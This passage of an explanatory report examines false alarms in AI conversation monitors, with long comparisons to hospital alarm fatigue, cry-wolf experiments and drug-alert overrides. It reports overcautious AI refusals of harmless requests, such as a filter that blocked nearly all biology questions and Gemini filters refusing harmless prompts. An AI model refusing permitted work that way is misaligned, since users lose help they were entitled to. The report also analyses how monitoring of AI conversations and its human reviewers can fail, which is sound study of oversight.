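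How a model turns down a request also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of a request and a response, eight each. The responses ranged from flat refusals to partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out the details that someone could act on. Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The reason behind the request hardly affected how people felt about the response.

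This suggests that a provider could make each false alarm less harmful to users without changing the monitor's threshold. TrajSafe, the monitor that can steer an answer toward something safer, takes a similar approach. But partial compliance helps only some users. It may satisfy someone who was curious about a poison, but not a nurse who needs to know the dose at which an antidote becomes necessary. The participants were also judging examples, so the study can't show how people react when refusals repeatedly interrupt their own work.

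### Reminders triggered by length

Some interventions apply to every conversation above a certain length, whatever its content. They use length as the danger score, so every harmless conversation that gets that long sets off a false alarm.

Length is some evidence of harm if harm is more common in long conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that half of harmful conversations pass the length limit but only 5% of harmless ones do. A conversation that passes the limit then has about a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, ten times the average. About 999 of every 1,000 interventions would still go to people who didn't need them, so a length rule makes sense only if the intervention inconveniences them very little.

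Fitzgerald argues in *The Long Conversation Problem* that one such intervention, Anthropic's "long conversation reminder", has serious downsides. Anthropic added these instructions to extended chats with Claude. They told Claude to skip flattery, evaluate the user's ideas critically and watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. Users could read them in the log of Claude's reasoning. Fitzgerald describes people who saw a friendly collaborator turn cold partway through a project and felt they were under suspicion. One user complained that every long conversation had become a discussion of the reminders.

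The article is an opinion piece with a few anonymous quotations and no measurements. Its description of the harm is still plausible, because the reminder changes how Claude treats the user's ideas for the rest of the conversation, whereas a crisis-line notice takes only a few seconds to dismiss. Many of the instructions would be reasonable if Claude always followed them, but users noticed the change in the middle of a conversation.

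Fitzgerald proposes making such mechanisms invisible, but Fable 5's users demanded the opposite. The article also asks for clear information about changes and for explicit consent, neither of which is possible if the mechanism is hidden. Training a model to behave consistently from the first turn would avoid the sudden change, but not the downside for users. In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that it had trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of the older conversations that Anthropic replayed to test for flattery, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5, which had less of this training.

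Some laws, including those in New York and California, require chatbots to tell users regularly that they are not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that these reminders may be useless or harmful for people who seek out a chatbot for company. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their reasoning. Studies show that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion is not human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding strengthens attachment. Reminding an isolated person that their only support isn't human may deepen their loneliness. In the worst case, they warn, it could encourage a wish to leave this reality and join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in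 their final message.

Studies of what companion users believe support the first part of the argument. But the claim that reminders cause harm is a prediction, and a single message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death. The researchers call for studies of when to send or withhold reminders. They also accept that reminders may help in some contexts and are probably less risky in less emotional conversations.

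A scheduled reminder can also fail to address the problem. If ChatGPT had reminded Allan Brooks every three hours that it was not human, he would have seen the reminder about 100 times over 300 hours. But his delusion was about mathematics, so the reminder would not have contradicted it.

### Do users leave?

No published study appears to track whether individual users come back after a false alarm. Providers have the records to do this, but none has released return rates after a refusal or a fallback. The public evidence comes from people who had a reason to speak up.

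In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, says users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. This is the most direct testimony that false alarms push people away, but customers of a routing company can change models more easily than most, and Perla's business benefits when they do. Axios does not say how many users left.

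*Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the rating of Google's Gemini app fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in reviews that followed a late-August update, and attributes the drop to stricter filters. The figures come secondhand from an app-tracking site. People who write reviews are not a random sample of users, and the update may have changed other things they disliked. Reviewers who gave low ratings may also have kept using the app. The article's dates are inconsistent. It is dated September 8 but describes a forum post that it dates to September 9 in one place and August 9 in another.

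Forum complaints have a similar weakness, because they give a count of unhappy users but not of users who had no trouble. The Register puts Claude's users at an estimated 18 to 30 million. If one in 10,000 complained, there would still be 1,800 to 3,000 complaints. Complaints can also understate the problem, since people who quietly switch to another product may never post anything. They can reveal what kinds of harmless requests set off a monitor, as the "hello!" report did, but not how many people it affects.

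Self-censorship is even harder to observe, because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask. In the closest documented case, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions for 30 days. Anthropic keeps this data partly to detect attacks and partly to reduce false positives. The foundation was reacting to the monitoring rather than to a false alarm, but its decision shows that some users will withhold material from a monitored system.

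A provider could measure departures without running a risky experiment. Harmless users who score just above the threshold get a false alarm, but they are otherwise nearly the same as harmless users who score just below it. The provider could estimate the effect of the alarm by comparing how many in each group return the following week. If 80% normally return, detecting a fall to 78% would take about 6,500 users in each group, a small number for a company with millions of users. The staggered August update allows another comparison, between biology users on Anthropic's own platform, who got the narrower filter first, and similar users on the cloud services that didn't have it yet.

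## What hospitals learned from monitor alarms

False alarms also burden the people who answer them, such as the reviewers who read flagged conversations. Hospitals have had this problem for much longer than AI companies. Researchers have counted bedside monitor alarms since at least the 1980s, and more recently have filmed nurses to measure how fast they respond. Most of the alarms needed no action. The evidence that these alarms make nurses miss important ones is weaker than the literature often suggests.

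### How a bedside monitor raises alarms

In intensive care, a monitor continuously measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen through electrodes and other sensors. The monitor raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds, for example when the heart rate stays below 50 or above 130. It also raises one when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, when an electrode comes loose, or when the signal is too noisy to read. The most serious alarms keep sounding until somebody silences them.

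Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two such patients would hear one about every four minutes. Even a low alarm rate per measurement can produce this many alarms. For example, a hypothetical monitor that compared eight measurements with their limits every ten seconds would make about 69,000 comparisons per patient per day, and if only 0.27% of them set off an alarm, there would be about 187 alarms a day.

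The study recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, about 85% were silent messages on a screen.

Fixed limits cause the most trouble when a patient's usual reading is close to the limit. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, while the limit was 130. For six days the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour, for the heart rate and for the rhythm, which the staff already knew about. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but didn't.

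The hospital's own settings also added noise. The manufacturer's default for accelerated ventricular rhythm, an abnormal heart rhythm, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to two beeps. That alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, although under treatment guidelines the rhythm needs no drugs.

### How many arrhythmia alarms were false

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded heart signals and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. Brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm, and the software also misread some pacemakers.

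The 88.8% is one minus precision, not a false alarm rate. It also covers only 0.5% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues recorded, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the heart-rate or oxygen alarms were false.

One patient produced 45% of the 12,671 alarms. The heart signal was weak in most of this patient's electrode readings, and the software registered the weak signal as missing beats, although one reading was strong enough to use. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

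The true alarms seldom required treatment either. Of 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, long enough for guidelines to recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The monitors raised 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms in total, or about 320 for each of those 12 episodes.

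### False, valid and non-actionable

Estimates of how many hospital alarms are false vary widely, though papers on alarm fatigue often say that nearly all are. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela et al., 2015) puts the share at 86% to 99.5%, and *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers et al., 2021) repeats the range. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo et al., 2024) cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. The same paragraph of that paper also states that 85% to 99% of alarms need no intervention.

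These numbers can all be right if they are based on different definitions of "false". An alarm is valid if it correctly describes the patient's body, and actionable if someone should also respond to it. If a crying child's heart rate really exceeds the limit, the alarm is valid but not actionable.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded both properties by filming patients' rooms at a children's hospital. The table compares their results with two older counts that sorted alarms similarly. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes Lawless's count, and *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes Tsien and Fackler's.

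| Study | False | Not false, but no action needed | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawless (1994), children's intensive care | 68% | 26% | 5% |
| Tsien and Fackler (1997), intensive care | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Bonafide and colleagues, children's intensive care | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| Bonafide and colleagues, children's ward | 61% | 38% | 1% |

The share of false alarms varies from 24% to 86%, but the share that needed no action is always at least 87%. The 86% at the bottom of the popular range comes from a count of false alarms in one unit in the 1990s. The top of the range seems to be the share of alarms that needed no action. Fernandes and colleagues are more careful, describing 80% to 99% of alarms as "false or clinically insignificant". Leaving out "or clinically insignificant" is enough to create the conflict. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, describes the 2015 study as counting "false"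 alarms, although Bonafide and colleagues avoided the word because they considered it misleading.

The widest review, *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016), found that the share of actionable alarms ranged from less than 1% to 36%. Its discussion section gives the non-actionable share as 74% to 99%, but the 36% figure, from one adult ward, implies a minimum of 64%.

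How often an alarm is actionable also depends on its type. In Bonafide and colleagues' intensive care sample, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable. Oxygen alarms were valid less often (83%), but 39% were actionable. Rhythm alarms are harder to classify. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by a colleague of Drew's, the right response is unclear for four of the six rhythms in the San Francisco study even when the alarm is true.

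A better sensor can prevent false readings, but preventing accurate alarms about harmless conditions requires changing the alarm limits or the rules for which conditions trigger an alarm. Fable 5's block on the giraffe question was a similar case, because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology.

### How nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. For each potentially critical alarm that went off while no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these response times by how many non-actionable alarms the same child's monitor had raised in the previous two hours. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of the times, in minutes.

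| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

This looks like alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after many alarms that needed no action. But the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how sick the children were. A nurse who has already checked on a restless child three times also has good reason to walk more slowly the fourth time. On the ward, the median response time in the group with the most alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest. The model's estimate for the group with the most alarms was high because some responses took about an hour.

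A larger study at the same hospital, published in 2017, did adjust for such factors. It covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. These things did:

| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
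| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse has only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more |
| An earlier alarm for this child needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if none did |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

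Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that years of exposure to non-actionable alarms may matter more than exposure in the last two hours. New nurses' faster responses fit this idea, but experienced nurses may also be better at telling which alarms can wait.

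The nurses did seem to be good at telling actionable alarms from the rest. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. The average response to these took less than a minute, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. Fifty alarms is a small sample, though, and the result may be partly circular. The 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable if staff intervened or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so. If the 2017 study used the same rule, a problem that went away before anyone arrived could have counted as non-actionable.

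In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) examined how nurses decide whether to respond to alarms. They followed ten premature infants in private rooms at a Dutch hospital for 2,369 hours, and the monitors and ventilators raised 5,967 critical alarms in that time. When an alarm sounded while the nurse was outside the room, a nurse came in within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

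Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heart-rate alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. The odds rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Differences between the infants explained another 30% of the variation. Nurses responded more readily to infants with an acute illness such as sepsis, and less readily to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen levels often dip and recover.

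These nurses did not feel overwhelmed. In a survey of 56 of them, most called critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went to the room immediately. Others first checked a handheld device or a central screen. An alarm could therefore be useful even if the nurse did not go to the room. Joshi and colleagues warn that removing non-actionable alarms could leave nurses unaware of changes in an infant's condition.

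### Deaths and alarm fatigue

In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient at a well-known US hospital. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, quoted by Drew and colleagues, reported that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

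In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, said in an alert that alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. The next year it made alarm safety a national goal. The Food and Drug Administration has also warned that patients have died after staff silenced monitors.

Incident reports can't show how often alarm fatigue kills, because they cover only cases in which a patient died. If nurses leave most alarms unanswered on an ordinary day, investigators will find unanswered alarms before many deaths, including some that a faster response would not have prevented. Comparing death rates among similar patients on units with many alarms and units with few would give better evidence, but it would require many hospitals because deaths are rare.

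Paine and colleagues concluded that the case for treating alarms as a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, incident databases and small studies. Of the 32 studies in their review, only two tested whether nurses with more alarms responded more slowly. One was the 2015 children's hospital study. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest. That study found no link between response time and false alarms in particular.

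Nurses often say that alarms wear them down. In Sowan and colleagues' 2015 survey of one cardiac unit, 38 of 39 nurses agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to turn alarms off when they shouldn't. More recent evidence linking alarm fatigue to patient care is still limited. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) surveyed nurses in children's and newborn intensive care and found only a weak association between their alarm fatigue and the reasons they gave for missed care. A one-time survey also can't separate the effect of alarms from that of understaffing, which could cause both the fatigue and the missed care.

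So it is well established that most alarms need no action, and plausible that this has contributed to some deaths. How many is unknown.

### What the remedies did to alarms and to patients

Hospitals can reduce alarms without buying a better monitor. The table gives results from studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed.

| Change | Alarms | Missed or delayed events |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients, compared with 2% |
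| 15-second delay, calculated from the same trial | Similar reduction | Would have delayed detection of sudden, severe drops |
| Wider limits and changed alarm priorities on a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Wider limits, delays, fresh electrodes and earlier end of monitoring on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient-day | No missed acute deterioration |
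| Fresh electrodes every day | 46% fewer | Not measured |

Wider alarm limits have the best evidence, because the oxygen result comes from a randomized trial in a recovery room. They also have the clearest drawback, since about four more patients in every 100 had low oxygen for over a minute. Alarms at the narrower limits had probably been prompting staff to act before oxygen fell further, so some alarms that looked unnecessary may have been preventing harm.

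Short delays before an alarm sounds reduce false alarms because many alarms end by themselves. Drew and colleagues found that 91% of alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart signal, lasted a minute or less. Such a change indicates a shortage of blood to the heart only if it lasts at least a minute. In studies that Fernandes and colleagues cite, delays reduced false alarms by 25% to 67%. Statistical methods can refine this approach by calculating how much evidence to wait for.

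But a delay uses up time that the patient may need. Joshi and colleagues' monitors already waited ten seconds before raising an oxygen alarm. Three-quarters of those alarms ended within 22 seconds, so delaying them by another 22 seconds would have removed most of them. Nurses who responded within 90 seconds typically took 56 seconds to arrive, so the time from the drop in oxygen to their arrival would have grown from about 66 seconds to 88. In very premature infants, low oxygen for more than 60 seconds is associated with death and disability.

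Setting limits for each patient could avoid this tradeoff in some cases, as with the San Francisco patient whose ordinary heart rate was above the limit. None of the studies in the review tested this approach separately, and it depends on staff being able to change the settings. In a simulation, Sowan and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive care nurses to do common tasks on their own hospital's monitors. Nearly all could adjust a patient's blood pressure limits, but only 16 could turn off the alarms for atrial fibrillation and an irregular heart rate. At the Philadelphia children's hospital, a nurse also needed a doctor's order to change the limits.

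The remaining approach is to monitor fewer patients. Paine and colleagues review programs that gave doctors criteria for when to stop monitoring. They report that monitor use fell, but not what happened to alarms or missed events. The children's ward in the table stopped monitoring patients earlier, but it also made other changes, so its results can't be credited to stopping earlier.

One hospital monitored the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward, using wide alarm limits and delays before alarms sounded. Alarms averaged only four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. The hospital had no earlier alarm count for comparison, and other improvements may have contributed to these declines. Still, the result suggests that monitoring everyone is workable if the threshold for an alarm is strict enough.

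Only five of the eight studies of remedies measured safety, and most changed several things at once. A study of one ward that found no missed events may just have been too small to detect a rare one.

### How far the comparison with AI conversations holds

Hospital monitors and conversation monitors are both meant to detect rare events by comparing a stream of measurements with a threshold, so most of their alarms need no action. In both settings, the alarms also concentrate on a few people, such as a patient with a weak heart signal or a student who asks about poisons.

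In the earlier 1-in-10,000 example, one alarm in 153 was correct at the best threshold. Precision was similarly low in the 2017 study, where one alarm in 235 was actionable, but nurses still quickly reached the patients with actionable alarms. So low precision alone doesn't always stop people from responding to the alarms that matter.

Most alarms in AI conversations, however, never reach a person. The software refuses or switches to a weaker model automatically, and repeated false alarms don't make it slower to respond. The hospital studies are therefore relevant mainly to human reviewers, relatives or friends who receive a notification, and developers who approve an AI agent's actions.

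Unlike a nurse, a friend whom a ChatGPT user has named as a trusted contact has no professional duty to the person at risk and can't lose a job for ignoring an alarm, so the friend might mute the notifications after two false alarms. Contacts should receive far fewer alarms than nurses do, but we can't infer how they would react to a false one from how nurses react.

Reviewers are closer to nurses, but they know less about the person. The Dutch nurses knew which infants had chronic lung disease and could check a live signal before walking to the room. Someone who reviews a flagged conversation is usually reading a stranger's words and can't see whether that person is all right. But the text remains available while the reviewer finishes another case. OpenAI aims to review possible self-harm cases within an hour, so the delays of several minutes that worry hospitals would matter less, except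 when someone is in immediate danger.

Reviewers also get much less feedback than nurses do. A nurse who enters the room can usually see within seconds whether the patient is in trouble, and after hundreds of alarms learns which ones to trust. A reviewer who dismisses a conversation as harmless may never hear what happened to the user, and so could repeat the same mistake for years.

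## Why people respond less to unreliable alerts

A nurse who is slow to answer a bedside alarm may doubt it, be busy with another patient, or know that it can wait. Laboratory experiments can separate these reasons better than hospital studies, because the researcher decides how many alarms are false. In a typical experiment, students do two tasks at once on a computer, and an alarm helps with one of them. They respond less to alarms that are often false, but how much less depends on whether they can check an alarm before acting.

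### Losing belief in the alarm

People respond less to warnings after false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), an early book on the subject, treats the effect partly as a loss of credibility and examines whether explaining what caused the false alarms restores that credibility.

People learn quickly how often an alarm is right. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, gave students 100 practice trials with an alarm and then asked them to estimate its hits, misses and false alarms. Most estimates were close to the true numbers. The paper also describes a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but slowly when only 25% were.

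People sometimes follow an alarm even when they know it is unreliable. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students monitor a simulated production process with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging.

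### Matching the response rate to the alarm

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all alarms or none.

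Matching may feel like a reasonable compromise, but it leads to more wrong decisions than an all-or-none rule. Suppose a share q of alarms is true, and a person who can't tell which ones responds to a share q of them. The share of correct decisions is then

q² + (1 − q)².

If q is 25%, the person decides correctly 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time.

If misses are much worse than false alarms, a reviewer should respond to every alarm, and matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are correct does far more damage. In the earlier 1-in-10,000 example, the monitor catches 77 harmful cases in a million, and one alarm in 153 is correct. A reviewer who acted on a random one in 153 alarms would act on about one of those harmful cases in every two million.

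In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students each ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm marked faulty containers. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct, and the students could not check them. When at least 70% were correct, students responded to almost every alarm. When only 10% were correct, they responded to an average of about 16% by the second half of the experiment. That average combines students who behaved very differently, so it doesn't show that each of them answered some alarms.

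Of the 35 students in the groups where at most half the alarms were correct, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring alarms made sense for them, because they lost the same two points for a miss as for a false alarm and could spend the time they saved on the other task. A provider whose alerts get a response half the time should find out whether each recipient answers half of them or half the recipients answer none.

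### Being able to check

Manzey and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 80 other students who could look up a perfectly accurate reading before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms.

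The less reliable alarms even led to better decisions. When 10% of alarms were correct, students made the right decision on 98% of them, compared with 82% when 70% were correct. This was because students with the more reliable alarm often acted without checking. But checking took time from the other task. Students with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders of chemicals per block of trials, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

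A longer check of about 14 seconds made little difference. Only three of 60 students in the third experiment ignored more than 80% of alarms. Workload mattered more, since adding another task in the fourth experiment changed how much being able to check helped.

These results suggest that people ignore unreliable alarms mainly when they have no better information. But the blocks of trials in the first experiment lasted only about 13 minutes, and every alarm was correct at least 10% of the time. Someone who reviews flagged conversations all day, with far fewer correct alarms, might not check as conscientiously.

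### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People can act when an alarm sounds and relax when it is silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the first compliance and the second reliance. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. For example, people can still trust a smoke detector's silence even if it goes off whenever someone makes toast.

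*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms of different quality. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials.

| Alarm | Response time when the alarm was right | d′ of student and alarm together |
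|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

In the same kind of trial, students whose alarm was often false took almost twice as long to report a failure as students who had no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the delay probably came from double-checking.

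False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. In the false-alarm group, silence always meant nothing was wrong, but the students' tracking was poor even before an alarm sounded, which suggests they were watching the gauge anyway. A simpler explanation may be that their alarm went off in 72 of the 80 trials, which gave them good reason to look at the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that looking early didn't make the responses any faster.

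Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, 2012) showed students a red or green cue before every image in a search task. Two groups saw green cues that were correct 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were correct 95% of the time relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were correct only 75% of the time gave the green cues no weight. Making the green cues less accurate did not change how students responded to the red ones.

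Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms made people trust the absence of an alert less, so the evidence is mixed. If this effect does occur, parents who receive alerts about a child's chats could become less willing to assume that no alert means no problem, and some might start reading the chats themselves. The effect matters less for reviewers who see only flagged conversations, because they never have to judge what the absence of an alert means.

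### When an alarm is worse than none

A 2007 synthesis of the literature by Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable can be worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites the synthesis, puts the threshold at about 75% and explains that people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. The alarm with 32 false alarms fits this pattern. It was right in 60% of trials, and students did worse with it than without it.

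Reliability in this estimate is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it is correctly silent, so the 70% figure does not mean that 70% of alarms must be correct. The 75% threshold corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 only if dangerous and safe cases are equally common and the aid makes both kinds of mistake equally often. When danger is rare, reliability is a poor measure of a monitor's performance. The monitor in the 1-in-10,000 example is right in 98.8% of cases although nearly all its alarms are false, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99%.

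The comparison with having no aid is also different for conversations, because reviewers can't read a million of them unaided the way a student can watch one gauge. A monitor that picks out about 1% of the conversations, including most of the harmful ones, is much better than no monitor, even if it slows the reviewers down.

### Rare targets, workload and habit

People often miss rare things even when there are no false alarms. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search images of luggage, and the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In a luggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely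 to Be Missed*).

Professionals also miss things they are trained to find. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers.

A monitor's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, so when most of its alarms are false, harmful conversations are rare in the reviewer's queue. Because they are rare, a reviewer could overlook one even while believing that every alarm deserves attention and opening each one.

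Researchers disagree about why this happens. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually have both fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand more evidence and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering. A general lapse of attention can't be the whole explanation, because in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looking for two kinds of target missed more of the rarer kind even though the total number of targets stayed the same.

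The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was adding occasional bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, and this also led to more false alarms.

Workload and habit could also weaken responses. Bliss's dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), found that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm changed response rates only modestly. People may also dismiss an alert out of habit, because they have dismissed many like it, without considering whether this one is true. An experiment could separate the four explanations by changing one factor at a time.

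| Explanation | Change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of belief | Tell people that the alarm has become more accurate | They respond more right away |
| Rarity | Add known harmful cases to the queue, with feedback | They miss fewer of the harmful cases they open |
| Workload | Remove the other task | They respond more to the same alarm |
| Habit | Change only how the alert looks | They respond more, at least for a while |

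The researchers would also need to log which cases people opened. People who no longer trust the alarm leave cases unopened, while people affected by the rarity of real danger open the cases but miss it.

### Drug alerts that doctors have already dismissed

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another one, the software often shows a warning, which the doctor can override. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centers around New York over three and a half years. These clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and accepted fewer than 1% of them. They also received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and typically accepted about a fifth.

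Many alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year. When a drug alert repeated, clinicians overrode it 99.9% of the time if they had overridden it at first, and 58.4% of the time if they had accepted it.

This could be habit or good judgment. A doctor who has decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient has no reason to change that decision when the prescription is renewed. Ancker and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate.

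Clinicians who received more reminders were less likely to accept them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so three more would correspond to a drop of about two-thirds. A five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. For drug alerts, the association with repeats was similar in size but no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

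The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Nor did clinicians simply tire of an alert over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

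Removing useless alerts can lower the override rate even if people pay no more attention to the rest. In one study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If half of all alerts had been ones the pharmacists always overrode, removing those would by itself have produced that drop, by doubling the acceptance rate from 7% to 14%.

Low response rates don't always mean that people are tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said the hospital's record system gave no effective alerts, so staff didn't rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved there". That person had stopped expecting useful alerts, which is closer to losing trust than to exhaustion.

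### One dangerous command among routine prompts

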